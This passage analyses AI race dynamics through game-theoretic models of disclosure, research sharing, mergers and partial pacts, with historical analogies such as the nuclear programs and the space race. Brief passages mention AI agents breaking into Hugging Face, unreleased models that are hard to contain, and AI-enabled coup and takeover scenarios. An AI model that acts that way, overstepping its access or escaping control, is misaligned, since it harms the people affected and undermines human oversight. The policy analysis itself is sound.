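The model also holds enmity fixed, although secrecy may increase it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that locking up information can interfere with building trust. Openness could therefore be safer than secrecy if it reduced enmity enough. When μ is 2, two hostile teams that hide their capabilities face a 33% risk. If openness reduced their enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk would be 23%, even though openness is more dangerous than secrecy at either level of enmity.

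### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory for a team that is almost level with its rival. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but made a higher score only improve the odds. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

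1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, a coin toss decides the winner. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at m = 6 and more than 99% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

Two states that know they are exactly level show why this matters. If both have chosen safety s, a small cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut costs ε/2, because the state has an even chance of winning. The gain and the cost balance at

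s = 2/(me).

With enmity at 0.9, both states take full precautions when m is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. Knowing that a rival is equally advanced is therefore dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to decide the race.

Disclosure can reduce or increase risk-taking in this model. If it shows that the states are far apart, the one behind would gain little by cutting corners, and the leader has room to be careful. If it shows that they are close, both may cut their precautions sharply. Without disclosure, a state that knows it is weak takes risks anyway, because it assumes its rival is probably stronger.

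Which effect is larger depends on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Of the three situations, private knowledge was the most dangerous until m reached about 6, and public knowledge was above that. As luck matters more, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because each can see that a small cut in safety would gain it little. States that know only their own capability change their behavior more slowly, because the gap between winner and loser is typically wider and a little more luck rarely changes the result.

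The harm from openness doesn't keep growing as m increases. In the limit, where the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% at these settings whether capabilities are public or private.

Armstrong and colleagues counted only the winner's precautions, but a laggard's tests can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed the model so that both states' precautions contribute to overall safety, which makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. When the states have no information, μ and enmity are both 1, and the higher score is certain to win, counting both states' precautions equally raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

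### How decisive the AI race is

Nobody can measure m directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues look at how confident competitors are about the remaining steps. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer how to build a bomb. The United States spent heavily to build one first and went ahead with the Trinity test, although some of its physicists still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

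In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against racing in response to hype about AI, partly because experts thought transformative systems were decades away, a reason that has since weakened. A race would be highly decisive if a small lead helped to produce a larger one, while competition for customers is much less so. On this account, openness becomes more dangerous when developers begin to think that the next advance will decide who wins.

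Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate the effects of disclosure with four historical cases:

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Long-range missile race: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the best evidence in favor of disclosure. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own force, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have made the buildup seem unnecessary.

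The space race shows the opposite effect. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite program low priority. The Soviet Union then launched Sputnik in public view in October 1957. President Eisenhower made the delayed American program a priority, and the United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik.

These cases show that both effects can occur, but they don't test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination, and some fit the model loosely. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons to avoid punishment by other countries rather than to keep a close competitor calm. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty also received help with civilian nuclear power, so knowing they were far behind was only one of their reasons for restraint.

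Learning that a rival is out of the race may not stop a developer from taking risks. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner whom Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war. In a plain-language summary of their work, the three researchers advise readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

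### Safety warnings that reveal progress

A developer can reveal how far it has got without meaning to. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders repair their systems. Competitors also learned from the disclosure that Anthropic had built a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

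Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, used this episode to ask whether a warning about danger could make a race worse. OpenAI expanded its own program of restricted access to cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic's disclosure, but Ding notes that public records can't show whether the disclosure affected OpenAI's release plans. The evidence that a rumor can redirect research is clearer. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

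In Ding's model, a laboratory that has found proof of a danger decides whether to publish it. Publishing leads others to put defenses in place, which lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both the laboratory and its rival. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that the sender may be ahead. The rival then decides whether to speed up, weighing the confirmed danger against the possibility that it is falling behind.

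Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they issue warnings less often. If the rival sped up after every warning, many advanced laboratories would stop issuing them. The remaining warnings would come mainly from less advanced laboratories, which the rival has less reason to chase. Over a wide range of conditions, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

A numerical example shows the effect of offering a reward for reporting. Suppose that 60% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that a report came from an advanced laboratory. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1. The cost of preparing a report is between 0 and 5 units, with every value equally likely.

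| | Reporting worth 1 unit | Reporting worth 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 10% | 20% |
| Less advanced laboratories that report | 15% | 30% |
| Warnings sent by advanced laboratories | 50% | 50% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 25% | 50% |

Doubling the value of reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Checking only whether the warnings were accurate, or what share came from advanced laboratories, would not reveal this increase.

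Voluntary warnings about dangers still reduce the risk of an accident overall, even though they sometimes spur the rival, if a lower chance of an accident is the laboratory's only reward for giving them. Reporting a danger and being chased both leave the laboratory worse off, so it would warn others only if the defenses prevented more harm than the chase caused. With outside rewards, a laboratory may publish a warning for the reward even when the warning does more harm than good. Ding finds that some reward can still reduce accidents if the laboratory itself has little to lose from them, but that the reward should be limited.

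Ding also considers adding a confidential channel, which reaches fewer people, alongside public warnings. This can make each public warning much less likely to provoke a rival. Defenders benefit from knowing about a particular flaw, and they can often act on that knowledge without the sender's competitors learning how advanced the sender is.

### Restraint that depends on seeing what rivals do

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Teams can't make agreements, check whether others are keeping them or respond to violations, so a team can use information about a rival only to judge how much safety to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a single choice, but they note that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because states can make their own conduct depend on what others do. Stafford and Trager (2022) add in *The IAEA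 Solution* that a model without repeated choices can't show whether the threat of a renewed race would make rivals keep an agreement.

Grace's first game shows how repetition changes the result. Played once, it leads both developers to race. Now suppose they play it round after round, and each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, after which it races forever. Mutual restraint is worth 0 in every round. A cheat earns 9 in each round until its rival finds out and −1 in each round after that. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now, and let L be the number of rounds before discovery. Cheating doesn't pay if

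δ^L ≥ 0.9.

If δ is 0.95, the developers can sustain restraint when discovery takes one or two rounds, but not when it takes three. If they never learn what the other is doing, no threat can restrain them, so complete ignorance, which was safest in the single-choice model, is now the worst case.

Faster detection doesn't help at every step, however. Fudenberg and Koh show this in *Racing to Ruin* by delaying the news that a rival has stopped for good. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and disaster would strike a continuing race after one unit of time on average. The possible outcomes depend on the average delay before a firm learns that the other has stopped:

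- If the delay is longer than about 2.3 units, two willing firms can stop at the same moment, although they may also race until disaster strikes.
- If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster. Each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.
- If it is shorter than about 0.6 units, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

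A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore remove one way for firms to arrive at restraint before it made another possible. This happens only at intermediate levels of trust. When two firms are each sure that the other will act sensibly, fast detection keeps both from going far past the point where they should stop, while very slow detection can let them race forever.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han can't settle whether openness helps, because no group played without seeing the other player's moves. The results suggest that seeing a rival's moves can encourage both unsafe and safe development. Participants tended to match a rival's unsafe move, but they were also more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe.

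Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When success strongly influenced which strategies players adopted, the most common strategy depended on the maximum chance of a setback. At 10%, it was to play unsafe every time. At 60%, it was to start unsafe and then respond to the rival's last move, and at 90%, to start safe and then respond in the same way. Players can use that last strategy only if they can see their rival's moves. The simulation is weak evidence about real people, though, because it matched the participants best when success had little influence and much of the behavior was noise.

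The single-choice and repeated models also concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' single-choice model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while restraint in a repeated game depends on knowing whether a rival is keeping to what it agreed. A developer that proves it has slowed down may also reveal how far it had got, but the two kinds of information can be partly separated. For example, an outside evaluator working inside a company could confirm that its models were below an agreed limit without telling competitors how far below.

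Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. They find that this bargain can hold even when neither side can fully check whether the other is complying, because the laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing.

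## Sharing research and merging projects

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, a leader shares discoveries to persuade a laggard to give up dangerous research. But anyone who receives a discovery can build on it. Developers that pool their research may therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner, even if their goal is to make AI safer. When developers merge, they pool everything they know and put it under one management.

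### How pooled research speeds up progress

Developers that work in secret solve some of the same problems, and each may be stuck for lack of an idea that another already has. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom sketches a simple model of this, in which building a powerful AI takes a certain number of key ideas and researchers come across each idea at a fixed average rate.

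Suppose a project needs five ideas to succeed, and each of two teams has a 50% chance of finding any given idea within a certain period. If the teams work separately, each has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of finding all five, so the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 6%. If they share every idea, they have a 75% chance of getting each one, because they lack it only if both teams miss it. Their chance of getting all five is then 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Sharing makes success about four times as likely with the same number of researchers. If the project needed only one idea, the chance that at least one team succeeds would be 75% with or without sharing.

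Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It leaves out the fact that a company that gives its ideas away earns less from them and may spend less on finding new ones. He therefore can't say whether a law or norm that forced developers to be open would speed up AI development or slow it down. His best guess is that one developer's voluntary openness speeds it up, especially openness about theory. A private exchange between two leading developers would weaken their incentives less than publication would, because they would still keep the ideas from everyone else.

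Safety research can also speed up AI development. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both safer and better at its tasks. They also mention the instruction to "think step by step", which improved models' results on many tasks. Evaluators use it to measure the most a model can do, and developers have built it into some products.

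### What an earlier date does to the risk

Suppose capabilities advance by 10 units a year and safety by 6, both starting from zero. If sharing research raises both rates by 25%, capabilities advance by 12.5 units a year and safety by 7.5, so the gap between them grows by 5 units a year instead of 4. But capabilities reach 100 after eight years instead of ten, and safety is at 60 at that point in either case.

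If the danger depends on how good safety is when the first system capable of causing a catastrophe appears, sharing changes only when that system appears. If the danger instead builds up year by year, sharing may increase it. If the chance of disaster in each year is proportional to the gap, developers that share run 25% more total risk over the first eight years than developers that don't. However, they run 20% less risk on the way to a capability of 100, because they get there faster. That would favor sharing only if the danger ended at 100, for instance because everyone stopped there.

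The example also assumes that sharing helps safety as much as it helps capabilities. But AI safety depends partly on law, inspection and public institutions, which developers can't speed up by exchanging papers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety rises at a speed that the firms can't change at all. The table shows how much this matters.

| What sharing speeds up by 25% | Years until capabilities reach 100 | Safety at that point |
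|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 60 |
| Capabilities and all of safety | 8 | 60 |
| Capabilities and half of safety | 8 | 54 |
| Capabilities only | 8 | 48 |
| Safety only | 10 | 75 |

Bostrom expects openness to help safety research less than capabilities research. Safety researchers already publish much of what they find, so further openness adds less to their work, and safety work may be harder to divide among many people. He noted in 2017 that the field of AI safety was probably growing faster than the rest of AI. As long as that remains true, if advanced AI arrives earlier, safety researchers lose the years in which they would have got the most done.

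Letting outsiders examine a system could also make it safer. Developers find out quickly if they have overestimated what a system can do, but they can overestimate its safety for a long time. Outsiders may correct that optimism. They also have less money at stake in the system's performance, so Bostrom thinks they may put more of their effort into safety than the developer would.

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about whether two years matter. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to want it sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has little reason to care about the date except for how it affects the chance that humanity survives. Getting superintelligence sooner leaves less time to prepare, which lowers that chance.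 But if advanced AI would protect people from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, getting it sooner would also shorten their exposure to those dangers.

Bostrom doesn't think that a little more openness would change the speed of progress very much. He worries more about its effect on competition.

### How sharing tightens a race

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom imagines a system that is finished except for its controls, which take another six months to design and test. A developer with a year's lead can finish the controls and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead has to choose between the two. The same problem arises if a safe system works more slowly than an unsafe one, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can use the slower system without losing that lead.

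A larger field is also more likely to include someone reckless. If each competitor has an independent 10% chance of being willing to proceed without adequate controls, the chance that at least one is willing is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten. Risk also rises with the number of teams in Armstrong and colleagues' simplest formula, because each team takes fewer precautions.

This argument against publishing methods applies less clearly to a private exchange. If the two leading developers share only with each other, they lose whatever lead one had over the other, but both move further ahead of everyone else. They could use their lead over the rest to slow down if they trusted each other to do the same, but without that trust they would be in a closer race.

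When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he argued for openness by saying that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom accepts that openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he adds that it also makes it harder for the world to act together, which could be disastrous if a future weapon were cheap to build and very hard to defend against.

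He thought that openness had few downsides while advanced AI was still far off, because by the time a method published early mattered, other people would have learned it. That reasoning weakens as AI systems become more capable. Mills says that Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models that they have struggled to contain, so a method shared now could go straight into a dangerous system. A developer could share its research early and stop later, but because everyone would know that it might stop, its openness couldn't serve as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

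A closer race is not always more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a risky technology. In each round, a state can wait, use a cautious version or use the most capable version it knows how to build. The most capable version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. States learn over time, and one that learns enough can use the technology without risk.

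A laggard in this model can compete only with a version of the technology it poorly understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. When the two states are very hostile and the laggard's version has a good chance of working, the laggard gambles on it, so catching up lowers the overall risk. When they are less hostile or the laggard is weak, it waits, so catching up raises the risk. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore make a desperate rival take fewer risks or bring a waiting one into the contest. Stafford and colleagues think reducing the hostility may work better than managing the gap, which they do not recommend as a first choice.

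### When safer methods lead to riskier choices

Research that only makes a system safer can still raise the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. A state may hold back its most capable system because it is too likely to fail. If research makes the system somewhat safer, the state may decide to use it, and its rival may then do the same.

In one of their examples, hostility is fairly low, the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, and one state starts ahead. The table shows the overall risk in their model as the most capable version becomes safer.

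| Chance of disaster per use of the most capable version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the cautious version | 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses the cautious version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both use the most capable version | 10% |
| 15% | Both use their most capable version throughout | 16% |
| 5% | Both use their most capable version throughout | 5% |

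Cutting the chance of disaster per use from 25% to 15% makes the contest about four times as dangerous. Further cuts reduce the danger, because the states have already chosen the riskiest option available to them. Yet even at 5%, the overall risk is slightly higher than at 25%, when nobody used the technology's most capable form because it was too dangerous.

In this model, very hostile states will use the most capable versions of their AI even when these are quite dangerous, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Sharing a small safety advance is therefore more likely to backfire between less hostile rivals, who have been holding back, than between very hostile ones. This suggests that greater trust may not make sharing safe, although reducing hostility never raises the risk in the model.

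Stafford and colleagues were thinking of fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers had held off from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial advance in safety might persuade those powers that the weapons were good enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such safety work until it removes most of the danger. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version of the weapons safer, so that states have a reason to choose it instead.

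AI developers could face the same temptation with systems they now consider too unsafe to release. If a technique fixed half of a system's known problems, its developer might release the system with the other half unfixed. No one knows how often this would happen, because the result comes from a theoretical model and not from data on how developers respond to better safety methods.

### Sharing only the safety work

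Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else. Risk compensation is a reason to doubt that the benefit is so clear, but the last row of the first table shows the potential gain. If developers can speed up only safety work, they reach the dangerous level of capability no sooner, and they have 75 units of safety instead of 60 when they get there.

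Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research come closest to this. They were concerned with rival states, mainly the United States and China, and considered four risks of working together:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help the rival to catch up.
- It might reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
- It might let the rival cause harm directly, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both sides use.

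They then looked for these risks in four areas of research.

| Area | Example | A main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data center's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States could push for standards that favor their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for safety research | The same computers can train dangerous systems |
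| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack | The tests could reveal secrets or show a developer what to improve |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, and protocols mostly write down what both sides already know, so work on either need not improve anyone's models. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure how much good each kind of cooperation would do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* points to another advantage of verification. Because verification doesn't make the most capable systems safer to use, it gives nobody a new reason to use them. It can also help rivals trust an agreement.

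Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were so simple that American officials could explain them without giving away how the weapons worked. Modern AI safety techniques are often much harder to separate from the systems they protect.

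Companies can share some things that states would find difficult to share. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse in simulations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Each company's tests may have caught problems that the other's missed. They tested only publicly available models, which limited what either could learn about the other's progress but also meant that the exchange did not address the risks of unreleased models.

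### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager model a deal in which one state shares research with another, even though this makes its rival more capable. Both states are working toward a breakthrough that will decide the contest, and neither knows how many discoveries away it is. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means a race.

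If the leading state keeps sharing its technology with the laggard, the laggard gets that technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. Only one state is then trying out new systems, so the expected number of accidents in any period is half what it would be if both were racing. The laggard also avoids mistakes that the leader has already made.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the leader is three or more ahead, it has so little to fear that it would rather stop sharing. Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager make losing a quarter as bad, the leader won't share however far ahead it is, because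 it has too little to fear from a race.

Money alone may not persuade a laggard to stay out of the race. A laggard that stops research and receives only money falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the outset. One large payment doesn't solve the problem either, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

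Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft simply banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them, several of which could have built them within a decade, objected that they would get nothing in return and won a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries have since had the ability to build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

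The evidence that this trade worked is mixed. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons and eventually to get them. One of these studies also finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons program. The promise of help persuaded some countries to join, particularly after India's 1974 nuclear test led most suppliers to require membership. Security guarantees from the superpowers and other influences also helped limit the spread of weapons, so the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence that the trade worked.

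For AI developers, the hardest part of the deal might be that a laggard must agree to let the leader reach the decisive breakthrough first. The laggard would have to believe that the leader would use the breakthrough tolerably well, and many of today's developers exist because their founders did not believe this about someone else. The deal also frees the leader from the pressure of the laggard catching up, but leaves it to the leader to decide whether to slow down and be careful.

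### Keeping findings back together

Developers can also coordinate on what not to share. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

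Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The weaknesses disclosed in December are in cryptography people rely on now, so publishing the details could help attackers before anyone replaces it.

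If one company had published its method, perhaps to get the credit, the other's silence would have protected nobody. In this case, coordination kept dangerous knowledge from spreading, whereas pooling research in public would have spread it. Withholding the dates also made it harder for rivals to judge how fast the companies' models were improving.

But two companies made these discoveries independently within months of each other, so others can probably make them too. The value of staying silent therefore depends on how people use the time before that happens. Both companies plan to move their own systems to unaffected encryption by the first half of 2027. They urged everyone else to switch, but people can't easily judge which of their systems to change first without knowing which algorithms are weak.

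Outsiders also have to trust the companies and the government about how serious the problem is. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reported both statements and objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. The objection has force even if everyone involved has acted well, because whoever knows about a flaw that others can't fix has power over them, and the public can't check how that power is used.

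### What a merger could achieve

Projects that merge no longer race each other. Suppose projects A and B are level, C is twelve months behind, and safety controls take six months to build. If A alone stops to build them, B takes the lead. If A and B merge, they can spend the six months and still be six months ahead of C.

However, C might respond to the merger by working faster. If it works 50% faster, it will finish its twelve months of work in eight, and the merged project's margin after the pause will shrink to two months. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), written for Forethought, discusses this problem for a single artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can) project shared by the United States and its allies, which would probably need heavy involvement by the US government. Hadshar and Davidson expect such a project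 to reduce racing among Western developers but are unsure how it would affect China. A faster American project might get so far ahead that racing became pointless, or it might frighten China into trying harder.

A merged project would not necessarily be faster. It could combine its members' chips and researchers, but it would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer separate projects might lead to fewer new ideas. A slower project would benefit those who want more time for safety, as long as outsiders don't overtake it.

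Merging also changes the chance of theft. If each of five separate projects has an independent 10% chance per year of losing its strongest model to thieves, the chance that at least one loses its model in a given year is 41%. A single project is therefore safer unless merging raises its chance of theft above 41%. Hadshar and Davidson count the smaller number of targets as a benefit. But the single project would be a more valuable target, and a thief who got in would get everything.

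If any one project's mistake could cause a catastrophic accident, fewer projects mean fewer chances for such a mistake. But a single project has no rival that might notice its errors, even basic ones, or show that a safer design works.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious rival that was about to build AGI first, which came close to offering a merger. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. If rivals had believed the promise, they might have felt less need to hurry, because losing to a well-run competitor would have meant joining it.

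OpenAI has never publicly acted on the promise, and in late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google. The only well-known merger approach came in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Reuters, the board asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Altman soon returned. The board made the approach because of a management crisis, not because it judged that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

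The promise was weak because OpenAI alone would decide whether to keep it. It had to judge whether a rival was close to success and cared enough about safety, and a company with investors and thousands of employees has strong reasons to answer no. Bostrom suggested that a trusted neutral party could monitor several projects and help them coordinate at important moments. Such a party would have made OpenAI's promise more credible if the company had to accept its judgment.

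### Who would control a merged project

The main objection to merging is that it puts the strongest AI under the control of very few people. When several developers have similar systems, a government or a rival can use one company's models to check or resist another's. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it can do this. Merging the leading developers would therefore make it easier to carry out the kind of takeover described in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, and a government that seized the merged project would also have an army and police.

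Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone having chosen it. Slower progress would make this much less likely, because competitors would have time to catch up.

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether a single Western AI project would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guess it would be bad, because it would concentrate power. They recommend working on how to make either a single project or several projects go better, instead of pushing for a single one.

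Bostrom leans the other way. He distinguishes a world that can act together from one that a small group has captured, and points out that the first could exist without the second. He thinks openness makes both less likely and that, for someone trying to reduce existential risk, its political effects look bad on balance. His disagreement with Hadshar and Davidson is about which danger is greater. A merger may be worth the risk of tyranny if many independent projects would probably end in an accident or an uncontrollable arms race. But if developers can manage the accidents while remaining separate, a merger creates a new danger for a smaller benefit.

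The choice also depends on who would run the project. A board answerable to several governments would be harder for one person to capture than a company with a single dominant executive. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* explores that option and includes a draft treaty. But the governments would have to agree on who controls the system before any of them knew what it could do. Sharing control among more people would also give more of them access to a system worth stealing.

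Developers could get part of the benefit of a merger while staying separate. Bostrom suggests they could own shares in one another, so that each gains something if another succeeds. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If each of two companies owns 30% of the other, the winner keeps 70 and the loser gets 30. Each company now has 40 to gain from winning instead of 100, so it has less reason to cut corners. Neither controls the other, and both can still refuse to take part in something dangerous. But the arrangement works only for rewards that shareholders can divide. It would do little to restrain someone who wanted to win for power, or who feared what a rival would do with that power.

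## Agreements that leave some developers out

Cross-ownership and promises to slow down restrain only the companies that take part. A partial agreement is an agreement to slow down that some capable developers do not join. The developers most worried about AI are the most likely to sign one. Grace recounts an objection from the writer Scott Alexander that pressure to slow down would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and the reckless ones would reach advanced AI first.

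While the members of a pact hold back, customers who want the most capable model will buy it from an outsider. The outsider can spend the money on chips, and researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems have a reason to join it. By the time the pact ends, the outsider may be too far ahead for the members to catch.

### When a pact raises the risk

Suppose four developers have equal chances of winning a race. Three are cautious, and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The fourth has a 40% chance. The total risk is

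0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%.

The three cautious developers then agree to slow down and spend more time on safety. This halves their chance of causing a disaster to 5%, but raises the outsider's chance of winning to 50%. The total risk becomes

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%.

All three members would now build safer systems than before, but a disaster is more likely. The total risk is 5% + 35% × q, where q is the outsider's chance of winning under the pact. The pact lowers the risk from the original 17.5% only if q is below about 36%.

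How much a delay helps the outsider depends on how far behind it starts. In the example, the pact triples the outsider's odds of winning, from 1:3 to 1:1. Suppose the pact delays its members by six months, and every six months of lead they gain or lose changes the outsider's odds by the same factor.

| Members' lead before the pact | Outsider's chance without the pact | Outsider's chance with it | Risk without the pact | Risk with it |
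|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| 6 months | 10% | 25% | 13.0% | 13.8% |
| 12 months | 4% | 10% | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| 18 months | 1% | 4% | 10.4% | 6.3% |

With these figures, the pact lowers the risk if its members start more than about seven months ahead. A pact among the leaders is therefore much safer than one among developers in the middle of the field.

Companies can sometimes pause briefly without falling far behind, even when there is no agreement to pause. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and still released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, soon afterwards. But OpenAI stopped only parts of its work, so this case is weak evidence of how far a six-month pause would set a company back.

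The example also assumes that the outsider stays as reckless as before. If it adopts the members' safety research and its chance of causing a disaster falls from 40% to 30%, the pact in the first row leaves the total risk unchanged at 17.5%. If that chance falls below 30%, the pact reduces the total risk.

Grace built a spreadsheet model of two rivals in which this effect can be decisive. In one of her cases, a developer faces a rival that puts everything into speed and would make somewhat worse use of a victory. Unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. If the developer puts everything into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but its rival gets half the benefit of that safety work. In the model, the developer does best by going as slowly as possible, though Grace expects most people to think it should race. She doubts that the model is very good and uses it mainly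 to show how unreliable such intuitions are. The result also depends on the rival using other people's safety research, which a developer that dismisses the danger might not do.

### Why coalitions stay small or ask for little

The cautious developers would do even better if they could bring the outsider in. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett explained why this is hard when no one can force anyone to join. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

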